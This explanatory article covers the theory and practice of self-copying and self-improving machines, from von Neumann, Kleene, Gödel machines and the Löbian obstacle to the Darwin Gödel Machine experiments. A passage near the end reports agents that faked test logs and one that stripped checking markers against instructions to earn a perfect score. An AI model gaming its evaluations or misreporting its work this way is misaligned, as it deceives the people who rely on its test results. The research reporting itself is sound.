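# AI systems that copy and improve themselves: whether they can be built, and whether the research can be stopped

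## What do self-replication, self-improvement and their combination mean?

A self-replicating, self-improving machine makes working copies of itself and improves its own design. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI systems began to write much of the code for their own successors. Some people hold that research towards such machines will go ahead whatever anyone decides, because rivals compete, progress is fast and existing AI speeds up the work. Their claim's plausibility depends partly on which kinds of copying and improvement they mean, since some kinds are much harder to achieve than others.

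The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the theory of self-copying machines in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines can reproduce without outside control and may grow more complex as they reproduce. The best-known statement of runaway self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine able to far surpass people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

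### How an AI system is built and run

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as the next word. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous collection of examples. Later stages of training reward the network for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The trained model is a file. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary external disk.

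Running the model means loading that file into the memory of suitable chips and giving it inputs; the weights normally don't change. Compute is the processing capacity, in chips and running time, used to train and run models. Training a large model takes vastly more compute than answering one question. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an experts' report that attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. An AI system trying to improve AI can work on the same things.

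A bare model only turns inputs into outputs. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary program code that supplies instructions, memory and tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and scaffold together as the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which calls the scaffold a harness, likewise says that a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory rather than being called once. A complete copy of an agent therefore needs the model's weights, the scaffold, whatever the agent has stored in memory, and a machine to run them on.

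### Grades of self-replication

Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself that can also copy itself, using resources it finds or is given. Copying a file is the easiest step towards this. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists instant duplication as one advantage AI programs would have over human programmers. But a copied file of weights is not a second system until something runs it.

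An agent replicates when it starts a working copy of itself, even on a machine that somebody has provided. It has to transfer the weights and the scaffold, install the software they depend on, launch the copy and check that it responds, but the provider has already done the hard part by supplying the machine. An agent that must obtain its own machine has to rent one with money it controls or break into one, and then keep it even though the owner can switch it off. Making the machine is much harder, because modern chips come from a supply chain of mines, chemical plants and factories that no single machine can reproduce today.

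Systems higher on this scale do a larger share of the work of replication themselves. No replicator does all of it, and even a bacterium needs sugar and water that it did not make. The claim that a system "can replicate itself" therefore means little without a description of what the system started with.

### Why a copy is never better by accident

Digital copying is exact. A computer can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from every bit of a file, before and after a transfer. If the two checksums differ, it discards the copy and tries again, so even the thousandth copy of a copy is the same as the original. Living cells, however, occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA. Most of these mistakes do nothing or do harm, but a few help, and natural selection spreads them.

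Selection cannot act on a lineage of exact copies, because they do not differ. The lineage can run for any number of generations and still have its original design, unless somebody, or the system itself, deliberately adds a step that changes it. Here, "copy" means a system with the same design as its parent, and "successor" means one with a changed design.

Copies of one model differ in some ways. Two copies may answer the same question differently because the software usually picks words partly at random, and they become less alike as they save different notes to their memories. One may run on faster chips. Engineers sometimes round the weights to less precise numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine, which usually makes it slightly worse. But the random choices and faster chips don't change the design, and the rounding is a deliberate change. Anything useful that a copy writes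 into its memory is an improvement made after the copying.

Exact copying also lets a system that has found an improvement pass all of it on to every later copy with just a file transfer, a benefit that biology mostly lacks.

### Grades of self-improvement

Self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds a successor, so that it does its tasks better. This requires a way to measure "better", which Chen and colleagues include in their definition as an evaluator: a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater, or another model that scores the result. Such a measure is easy to find for a program with a single job. Yampolskiy points out that general-purpose software may gain in one area but lose in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement.

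| What changes | What the system does | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Criticises its own draft and revises it | Until the task ends |
| The scaffold | Rewrites its instructions, tools, memory or control code | Until someone undoes the change |
| The weights | Produces its own training examples, tasks or scores, and trains on them | As long as those weights stay in use |
| The design of the model | Devises a new model or training method and trains a successor | It passes to the successor |
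| The chips | Designs faster or cheaper processors | It serves every model that runs on them |

Revising an answer leaves the system unchanged, so it barely counts as self-improvement. Changing the scaffold is the clearest case of an agent rewriting itself, because the scaffold is code and text that the agent can read and edit. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, but less stable. A model retrained on examples and scores it produced itself can improve only as much as their quality allows.

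Designing a successor means doing AI research. The AI company Anthropic describes the automation of this work in stages, which Chen and colleagues borrow. At first people write all the code. Then chatbots help them, then agents code on their own, and then agents delegate to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", agents design and train the next model. Whichever row of the table describes what changes, a person may approve each change, only audit the results of an automatic test, or take no part.

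Yampolskiy does not count buying more hardware as self-improvement. He grants that almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but the upgrade does not make the program better at improving itself. To qualify, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the kind it has.

### What makes improvement recursive

Improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, which Yampolskiy describes as getting "better at getting better". Applying a program to itself is not enough. He gives the example of an optimizing compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and makes the resulting programs faster. Run on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. The compiler runs faster, but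 it is no better at finding ways to speed up code.

Good's argument is about a machine that does get better at the relevant task. Chalmers (2010) sets out the steps in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can then design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it, provided that each machine does what it is capable of. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His full sentence, which Gizmodo reprints, adds a condition that quotations often leave out, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

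In Yampolskiy's account, a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow larger with time. This makes a prediction part of the definition. A process can be recursive and still produce smaller and smaller gains, if the remaining problems get harder faster than the system gets better at solving them. Suppose a system improves by 10% in the first round, and by half the previous percentage in each later round. It will never be more than about 21% better than it was at the start, even if each round's improvement makes the next one larger than it would otherwise have been.

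Chen and colleagues draw a different distinction. They use bounded self-refinement to mean improving a system against a fixed external standard, and reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for cases where the standard or the method of improvement also changes. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey fall into the first category.

### Three ways to combine copying and improving

Von Neumann wanted one machine to have both abilities. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls his goal an "evo-maker-replicator", a machine that copies itself, performs other useful tasks, and can evolve into more complex versions. Software can combine the two abilities in different ways, and what the copying contributes varies a good deal among them.

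The simplest way to combine the two is to improve one system and then copy it. Every commercial model release follows this pattern, since a company trains one model and then runs many instances of it. Here, copying spreads the improvement but does not help produce the next one.

A system can also copy itself with changes and keep the best results, as in selective breeding. Ren and colleagues trace this approach to 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their paper, in which a system generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. Digital copying doesn't introduce variation, so a program has to make the changes, at random or by design, and an evaluator has to pick the best variants. Building and testing each variant takes compute, so the method is slow when a single test requires a full training run.

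Many copies can also work together on one successor, as a research staff would. According to Chalmers, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers in 1985. Chalmers calls this a "population explosion". Yampolskiy adds that copies of one AI could pursue a common goal without much coordination overhead. When copies work together this way, self-replication and self-improvement reinforce each other. More copies do more research, and if the research makes the software more efficient, the same chips can run more copies.

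### Four test cases

A computer virus copies itself onto machines without their owners' permission, but it does not improve itself. Some viruses rewrite their code with every copy. Yampolskiy classes this as self-modification rather than self-improvement, because it hides the virus from detection software without changing the underlying algorithm. Later disguises are no better than the first, so improvements do not accumulate, even if hiding counts as part of a virus's job.

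A bacterium builds its own hardware from simple nutrients, which no computer does. An individual bacterium does not redesign itself, but its lineage improves through copying errors and selection. This improvement is hardly recursive. For example, a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar does not usually make the next useful mutation more likely.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. Within days it could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* offers it as an illustration of Good's idea, though it fits only in part. The program did improve in a loop, because it retrained its own weights and each stronger version gave the next one stronger games to learn from. But the learning procedure and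 the goal of winning stayed as DeepMind's engineers had set them, and getting better at Go didn't make the program better at designing Go programs. It also didn't replicate itself, since the engineers decided how many instances ran and where.

The hardest case to classify is a company that uses its current model to train the next one. Many instances of the current model write code and run experiments to build a single successor, on machines that the company provides. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote, as quoted in Scientific American, that this was not yet self-improving AI but "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Ten years earlier, Yampolskiy had called the work of such teams of people and AI indirect recursive improvement, rather than self-improvement, because the human scientists stay the same. But the company and its models together do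 form a system that improves itself, and the improvement is recursive if each new model makes the next one easier to build. Whether the model alone improves itself depends on how much of the work people still have to do. According to an Anthropic essay, as described by Chen and colleagues, the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software by May 2026, while people still chose which research problems to pursue.

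## Can a machine build one better than itself in principle?

Living things seem to show that a maker need not be more complex than what it makes. They produce others like themselves, and over long periods simple organisms have had far more elaborate descendants. Ordinary manufacturing suggests the opposite, since a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. If that held everywhere, machines could build only simpler machines, and their descendants would soon be too simple to build anything. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a volume of von Neumann's lectures and manuscripts published in 1966, after his death, states this intuition more precisely. A machine that makes another must apparently contain a complete description of it and the rules for putting it together, so it contains more than its product. Nobody in the 1940s understood cells well enough to explain how living things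 get around this limit, so von Neumann looked for the answer in a machine he could specify completely on paper.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut. It works by catching parts and joining them. The choice of parts matters because parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, while single atoms would turn the problem into one of chemistry.

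Von Neumann's design has three components. The constructor A reads a description of any machine X and builds X. The copier B duplicates any description. The controller C makes the other two act in the right order. With φ(X) standing for the description of X, the process runs as follows:

1. C makes B copy φ(X).
2. C makes A build X by following one copy.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

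The machine can also build itself, because X can be any machine, including A + B + C. Given its own description, it becomes (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which produces a second (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) that can do the same. Von Neumann showed that this argument is not circular. A, B and C work for every X, so an engineer can design them first and then write the description of A + B + C.

A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own body is harder to build than one that works from a description. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been inspected. A description can be a simple chain, which a copier duplicates link by link.

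But the offspring needs a description too. If φ had to cover the description as well as the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the same description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore only has to cover A + B + C. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, calls this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. Living cells also use DNA in both ways. Some of their machinery translates genes into proteins, and other machinery copies the DNA. Von Neumann had the scheme by 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

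### How the offspring can exceed the parent

Self-copying alone only keeps complexity level. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, added a further part F, which can be any device at all. Suppose the machine A + B + C receives a description that includes F:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + F) → (A + B + C + F) + φ(A + B + C + F)

The parent had no F, but the offspring has one and passes it on. A random change to the part of the description that covers F replaces F with a different device, F′. The offspring can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit F′. A random change to the parts that cover A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* attributes the design's capacity for growing complexity to the copier, which can duplicate the description of any machine, however complicated.

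This answers the original intuition only in part. As von Neumann acknowledged, the description must contain the product's complexity and is probably larger still. So although the constructor alone can be simpler than what it builds, the constructor and its description together cannot. Later mathematicians made this point exact with algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By that measure, a program that runs without outside input cannot produce anything much more complex than itself.

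But length of description is a poor measure of ability. A long string of random digits is as complex as a string of that length can be, but it does nothing. AlphaGo Zero's learning program and the rules of Go are both short compared with the finished network's weights, yet computation turned them into a player stronger than any human. A system can also take in measurements, experimental results or random numbers from outside, in which case the bound on its output no longer applies. So the part of the intuition that is correct does not rule out improvement.

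Von Neumann also thought that machines below some minimum level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equals or superiors, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the minimum, but said that nobody yet knew how to define or measure this kind of complexity.

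Later designs show how much the number depends on the rules. For a second model, von Neumann replaced the reservoir with a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all change state at the same time according to their neighbours' states. His version has 29 possible states per square, and *From Idea to Reality* puts the machine and its description at about 200,000 squares. Edgar Codd's version used only 8 states, but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* his machine needed about 100 million squares, which a later designer cut to 94,794. Christopher Langton then built a self-copying loop of fewer than a hundred squares by dropping the requirement that the machine be able to build anything else. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) points out that Langton's work showed self-reproduction does not have to be a special case of universal construction, so the threshold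 for copying is distinct from the threshold for producing something better.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* proves the surmise for one formal model. It assigns each entity a "generation rank", which in most cases falls from parent to offspring. An entity can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. The proof shows that such thresholds can exist, but it doesn't give a value for any real machine.

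### Programs that contain their own text

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the equivalent result for software in 1938. His recursion theorem says that a program can always obtain its own complete text and use it in a computation. More exactly, take any computable procedure g that accepts two inputs, the text of a program and some further data y. There is a program e that, on every input y, gives the same result as g applied to e's own text and y:

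e(y) = g(e, y)

The simplest case is a program that prints itself. The trick also works in English:

*Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again, including the quoted part. The words outside the quotation marks act as instructions and the same words inside act as data, just as in von Neumann's machine. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

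```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second inserts a quoted copy of the template into the template and prints the result, which is the original program.

Such a program can do more with its text than print it. Fenner (2024) stresses in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that a machine can refer to itself while doing other work. It could count its own instructions, search itself for errors, or print a changed version. If g is a procedure that makes any program faster, the theorem guarantees a program that applies g to itself, but it does not supply g. A program can easily get access to its own text, and the hard part of self-improvement is finding a change that helps. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output, so no general method can check that a rewritten program still does its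 old job.

### A line of ever stronger provers

In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), John Myhill argued that a machine could improve on itself as well as copy itself, producing an endless line of descendants, each able to prove more theorems than its parent. One way to construct such a line uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

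Suppose machine M₀ derives theorems from a standard set of arithmetical axioms T₀. It builds M₁, which has the same axioms plus one more, the statement that T₀ is consistent. M₁ can prove everything its parent can and at least one thing that its parent cannot. M₁ then builds M₂ by the same rule, and in general

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "Tₙ is consistent".

The rule for adding axioms never changes, so a finite description is enough to start an infinite line of machines. This refutes the claim that a machine's offspring can never surpass it in any respect.

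M₁ need not be faster than M₀ or better at designing machines, however, so the gains are not recursive. The first design also determines every later one, so a single machine could run through the axioms of every generation in turn and print all the theorems that any descendant would ever prove.

The line also depends on the starting axioms being sound. A set of axioms can be consistent and still imply false statements, including the statement that it is inconsistent. If T₀ were like that, M₁'s extra axiom would contradict the others. M₁ would prove more theorems than its parent, but only because contradictory axioms prove everything, so its theorems would be worthless. M₀ cannot rule this out from its own axioms, so although building a stronger successor is easy in this setting, proving that it is reliable is much harder.

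### Improvement by proof

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change would be an improvement. One part of its program deals with the outside world and collects rewards, and another part searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its environment, the reward it should maximise, and its complete initial program, including the proof searcher. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches.

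The Gödel machine accepts a change only if, according to its axioms, waiting for a better one has a lower expected value. A machine that accepted any improvement might take a small gain that prevented a larger one later. Because the Gödel machine can replace every part of its program, including the proof searcher, its improvements can be recursive.

Chen and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as a theoretical endpoint, conceived decades before any system could plausibly attempt it. Yampolskiy groups it with brute-force searches through possible programs, which he considers optimal in theory but computationally infeasible in practice. Some helpful changes may have no proof, and the machine would never make them, even with unlimited time. Its proofs also rely on axioms that describe its environment, so if those axioms are wrong, it can validly prove that a harmful change is helpful. The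 later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a further difficulty. Let T be a set of axioms at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, and P any statement. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. So T cannot prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can also prove the statement.

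Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving from a formal theory T that the action is safe. Suppose this agent is deciding whether to build a successor that uses T and follows the same rule. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, only that it will have proved each of them safe. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore prove, for every possible action b, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe itself, so it can't get the general guarantee it would need to hand over decisions it hasn't worked through.

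The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation is weaker than the last, as the old intuition about makers and products would predict. A successor with stronger axioms is at least as hard to approve as one with equal axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for some idealised agents, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

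None of this stops a machine from building a better one, though it does stop a certain kind of machine from proving in advance that it should. Engineers almost never prove that a new product is safe in every situation. They test it and accept some risk, and a machine could do the same. But testing wouldn't give it a guarantee that lasts over many generations. If every change had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a series of 100 changes would have a 63% chance of introducing at least one.

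### Errors in copying

Chance errors set another limit, which matters most to replicators that improve by mutation and selection. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked it out in 1971, in a theory of how the first self-copying molecules could have evolved. Suppose a description has L symbols, and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability u. The share of copies without any error is (1 − u)ᴸ, or roughly e^(−uL). Suppose also that the correct version leaves s times as many offspring as the faulty ones. It keeps its place in the population only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means

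L < ln(s) / u.

With a tenfold advantage (s = 10) and one error per million symbols, the longest description that selection can maintain is about 2.3 million symbols. In a longer description, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the original is lost. Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. The formula counts only symbols that cause harm when changed, and it treats all faulty versions as equally bad.

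Digital machines can largely overcome this problem by using extra resources to check for errors. A one-terabyte file of weights has 8 trillion bits. If every bit mattered, the formula with s = 10 would require fewer than about three errors in 10 trillion bits, and ordinary error checking can achieve a far lower rate. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann showed that a modest amount of redundancy can greatly improve reliability. A machine that makes one error in 10 billion operations will make about 100 errors in a task of a trillion operations. If three such machines compare results after every operation and go with the majority, the chance of failure over the whole task drops to about one in 33 million.

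A lineage that improves only by mutation and selection needs an error rate below Eigen's limit but above zero, because selection can't improve a lineage whose copies are all identical.

### What artificial evolution has achieved

The theory allows replicators to grow more complex without a designer. Experiments with self-copying programs began in 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, ran them on the group's new computer. *From Idea to Reality* describes how the experiments developed. In his first trials, which he had done by hand on graph paper, numbers copied themselves along a row of squares and mutated when two landed on the same square. The population adapted and then stalled, because the numbers could never become anything more than numbers. Barricelli changed the rules so that each number needed a neighbour's help to reproduce. Cooperating groups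 appeared, and later parasites and the ability to repair damage. In further runs around 1960, groups competed for squares by playing a simple board game. Their play improved in several runs but not consistently, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted the improvement.

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, the replicators were real programs. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a simulated computer's memory. The simulator introduced random errors and deleted mostly older programs when space ran out. Parasites of 45 instructions evolved that had lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance to them. Some later programs copied themselves with only 22 instructions. Ray had planned none of these strategies. But the programs mostly got faster at copying themselves, and a short program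 takes less time to copy.

Avida, a related system, rewarded other abilities as well. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). At the start, their programs could copy themselves but could not do logic. The researchers gave extra running time to any program that evolved to compute a logical function, and more for harder functions. In 23 of 50 populations, programs evolved to compute the hardest one, which checks bit by bit whether two numbers are equal. When the researchers rewarded only that function, none of 50 populations evolved it. So random mutation and selection can build a complex ability, at least when there are useful steps on the way, which in this experiment the researchers had chosen.

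The evoloop, which Hiroki Sayama introduced in 1999, is a variant of Langton's loop in which the copies collide and sometimes change one another. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) presents it as proof that Darwinian evolution can happen even under deterministic rules. The variation comes from the collisions between loops, not from a random number generator. In the original experiments, however, selection favoured small loops because they reproduced faster, and the smallest viable ones eventually took over.

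These systems produced surprises early on and then mostly levelled off, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that their worlds are too simple, so once the programs have mastered everything the environment rewards, there is nothing left to select for. Barricelli's board game fits this explanation, because the game stayed the same while the players evolved. *From Idea to Reality* cites a recent criticism that this held back open-ended evolution, and Barricelli's last paper, from 1987, proposed replicators that could shape their own surroundings. Others suspect that the experiments are too small, since life on Earth has had billions of years and enormous populations. The programming languages may also be at fault, if they make most routes to a more complex program pass through versions that don't work.

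It is unclear how to tell whether evolution has levelled off. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed statistics that track how many new components persist in a population. By that measure, the fossil record showed unbounded growth, but an artificial world called Echo did not. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his own system, Geb, had passed the test. Geb's simulated creatures were far less varied than living things, so the test may be too easy. The experiments therefore support the claim that unguided replicators can improve, but not that they will keep improving for as long as they run.

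### How much "possible in principle" settles

In his manuscript, von Neumann promised positive answers on whether machines could build machines and reproduce themselves. He was more cautious about whether they could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, because he thought any answer would have limited relevance until somebody defined "efficiency" more clearly. He described his theorems as existence proofs and did not claim that his constructions were the best or simplest possible. His designs leave out fuel and repair. The first working simulation of his cellular machine did not appear until 1995, and it was somewhat simplified.

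A machine can produce one better than itself, and no known theorem rules out its designing a better designer. Von Neumann's construction and Myhill's line of provers show this in theory, and human engineers show it in practice whenever they build a Go program that beats them. Löb's theorem and Eigen's threshold apply only to particular ways of improving, and a machine that tests its successors and checks its copies avoids both.

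But no theorem establishes how much better the next machine will be, or how much work finding it will take. Good's argument requires more than the existence of a better design. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers's version assumes each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. The constructions in this section don't support that assumption, because their gains come from a description that somebody supplies, a fixed rule for adding axioms, or a great many random trials. In 2015, Yampolskiy saw the field's fundamental open problem as whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one, a question that only experiments with actual systems can settle.

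## How do existing AI systems rewrite and retrain themselves?

Programs that rewrite themselves are older than language models. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code and could generate, change and test them. According to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. So EURISKO could change itself but couldn't reliably evaluate whether a change had helped. Early self-modifying systems also had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where most changes break something. Language models make that search much easier because they can propose changes that a programmer might make. Those changes still need to be evaluated, and poor evaluation can undo the benefit of good proposals.

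### Revising answers and improving the improver

When a system only revises its own answer, the same model often evaluates the result. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Jie Huang and others in which language models without outside feedback mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. They also describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. New information per round fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress. Revision works better on code, because a test suite can run the program and show what fails.

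The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2024, improves a program instead of an answer. It starts with a short "improver" that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code as input, and rates each new improver by the scores of the programs it produces for a set of other tasks. The language model proposed well-known search strategies, such as genetic algorithms, and the rewritten improvers beat the original. STOP is recursive in a narrow sense, since the improver improves itself, but the language model, the tasks and the scoring functions never change.

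### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a whole coding agent rewrite its scaffold, with tests in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

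1. It chooses a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. It usually picks, at random, a task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the failed attempt and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code.
4. A program tests this child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
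5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the formula for the first step. An agent that solves a share s of its tasks and has c children gets the weight

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to that weight. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves a fifth has about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight has also dropped to 0.05, so the system is about as likely to try the weaker one.

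Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Selection can exaggerate these gains. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose more than on the full benchmark, from 14% to 38%. The SWE-bench score may be too high for the same reason, because it comes from a subset of tasks that also guided the search.

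The successful changes were ordinary engineering. The agents became able to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, to attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt, and to take earlier attempts into account. The changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The gains transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20%.

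Two further runs on SWE-bench each left out one part of the method. When the original agent did all the editing, so that the editor never improved, the best score was 39%. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the best score was 23%. The archive mattered partly because worse agents sometimes led to better ones. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

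The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest working example of copying and improvement in one system, since each child agent is an altered copy of its parent. But the copying is easy, because a child is a folder of program code and uses the same language model as its parent, on a company's servers. The agents don't copy weights, find machines to run on or pay their own running costs. People supplied the model, the compute and the tests, and the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and admitting children. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training scripts and retrain the model, but left this out because of its cost and complexity.

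Some agents also learned to cheat. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, describes agents that wrote fake logs of tests they had never run. The logs became part of the text the model worked from, so the agents later treated their changes as tested. The researchers then asked the system to fix this, and scored agents with a program that used special markers in the output to check whether they had really used their tools. Many agents found real fixes, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, even though it had been explicitly told not to. The researchers caught this because the archive preserves every change. An automatic loop in which nobody reviewed the changes would have kept the agent as its best result.

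### Good edits or good selection?

A system can improve by making changes more or less blindly and keeping the ones that happen to help, as biological evolution does, so a rising score does not prove that the agents' edits were well aimed. Researchers can test whether they were by using the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. For each edit, the system draws one task at random from all the tasks that the parent failed, and the log of that failure is meant to guide the edit. If it does, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

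Rong He examined 145 edits from six runs and did not find that edits helped more with the task that had prompted them. Child agents solved that task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. The analysis had about a 96% chance of detecting a true advantage of 10 percentage points. The logs could still have been useful, because an edit that helps equally with every task gives no advantage on any one of them, and o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. The agent that made the edit saw only the proposal, not the failure.

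The typical edit also did little, fixing about seven of 58 tasks and breaking about six. Rong He then simulated runs in which edits had no effect on average but varied about as much as the real ones. With the archive and the usual selection rules, the best simulated agents reached a median score of 51%, almost exactly the real result. Selection among edits that don't help on average could therefore explain the whole gain, although the simulation doesn't show that it did. Scores also varied so much between simulated runs that luck could explain the difference between 50% with self-editing and 39% with a fixed editor, since each figure comes from a single run.

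Zhang and colleagues had assumed that a better coding agent would also be better at modifying itself, which would make its improvement recursive. In the logs, edits by stronger agents did not raise scores by more than edits by weaker ones. But over time, agents that edited themselves more often produced children that worked at all. On SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working child rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, apparently because its descendants had changed too much for it to edit them reliably. This is some evidence of a recursive gain, but the gain is limited, because even perfect reliability would produce only about 2.3 times as many working children as a 43% success rate.

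A model can use feedback to guide an edit if it is shown the failure directly. In a controlled experiment by Rong He, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered questions by following a page of written instructions. It was then given a question it had answered wrongly, along with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions corrected that answer 52% of the time and its other wrong answers 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 percentage points because the model lost more correct answers than it gained. Many of these losses came from changes to one line about the length and format of answers.

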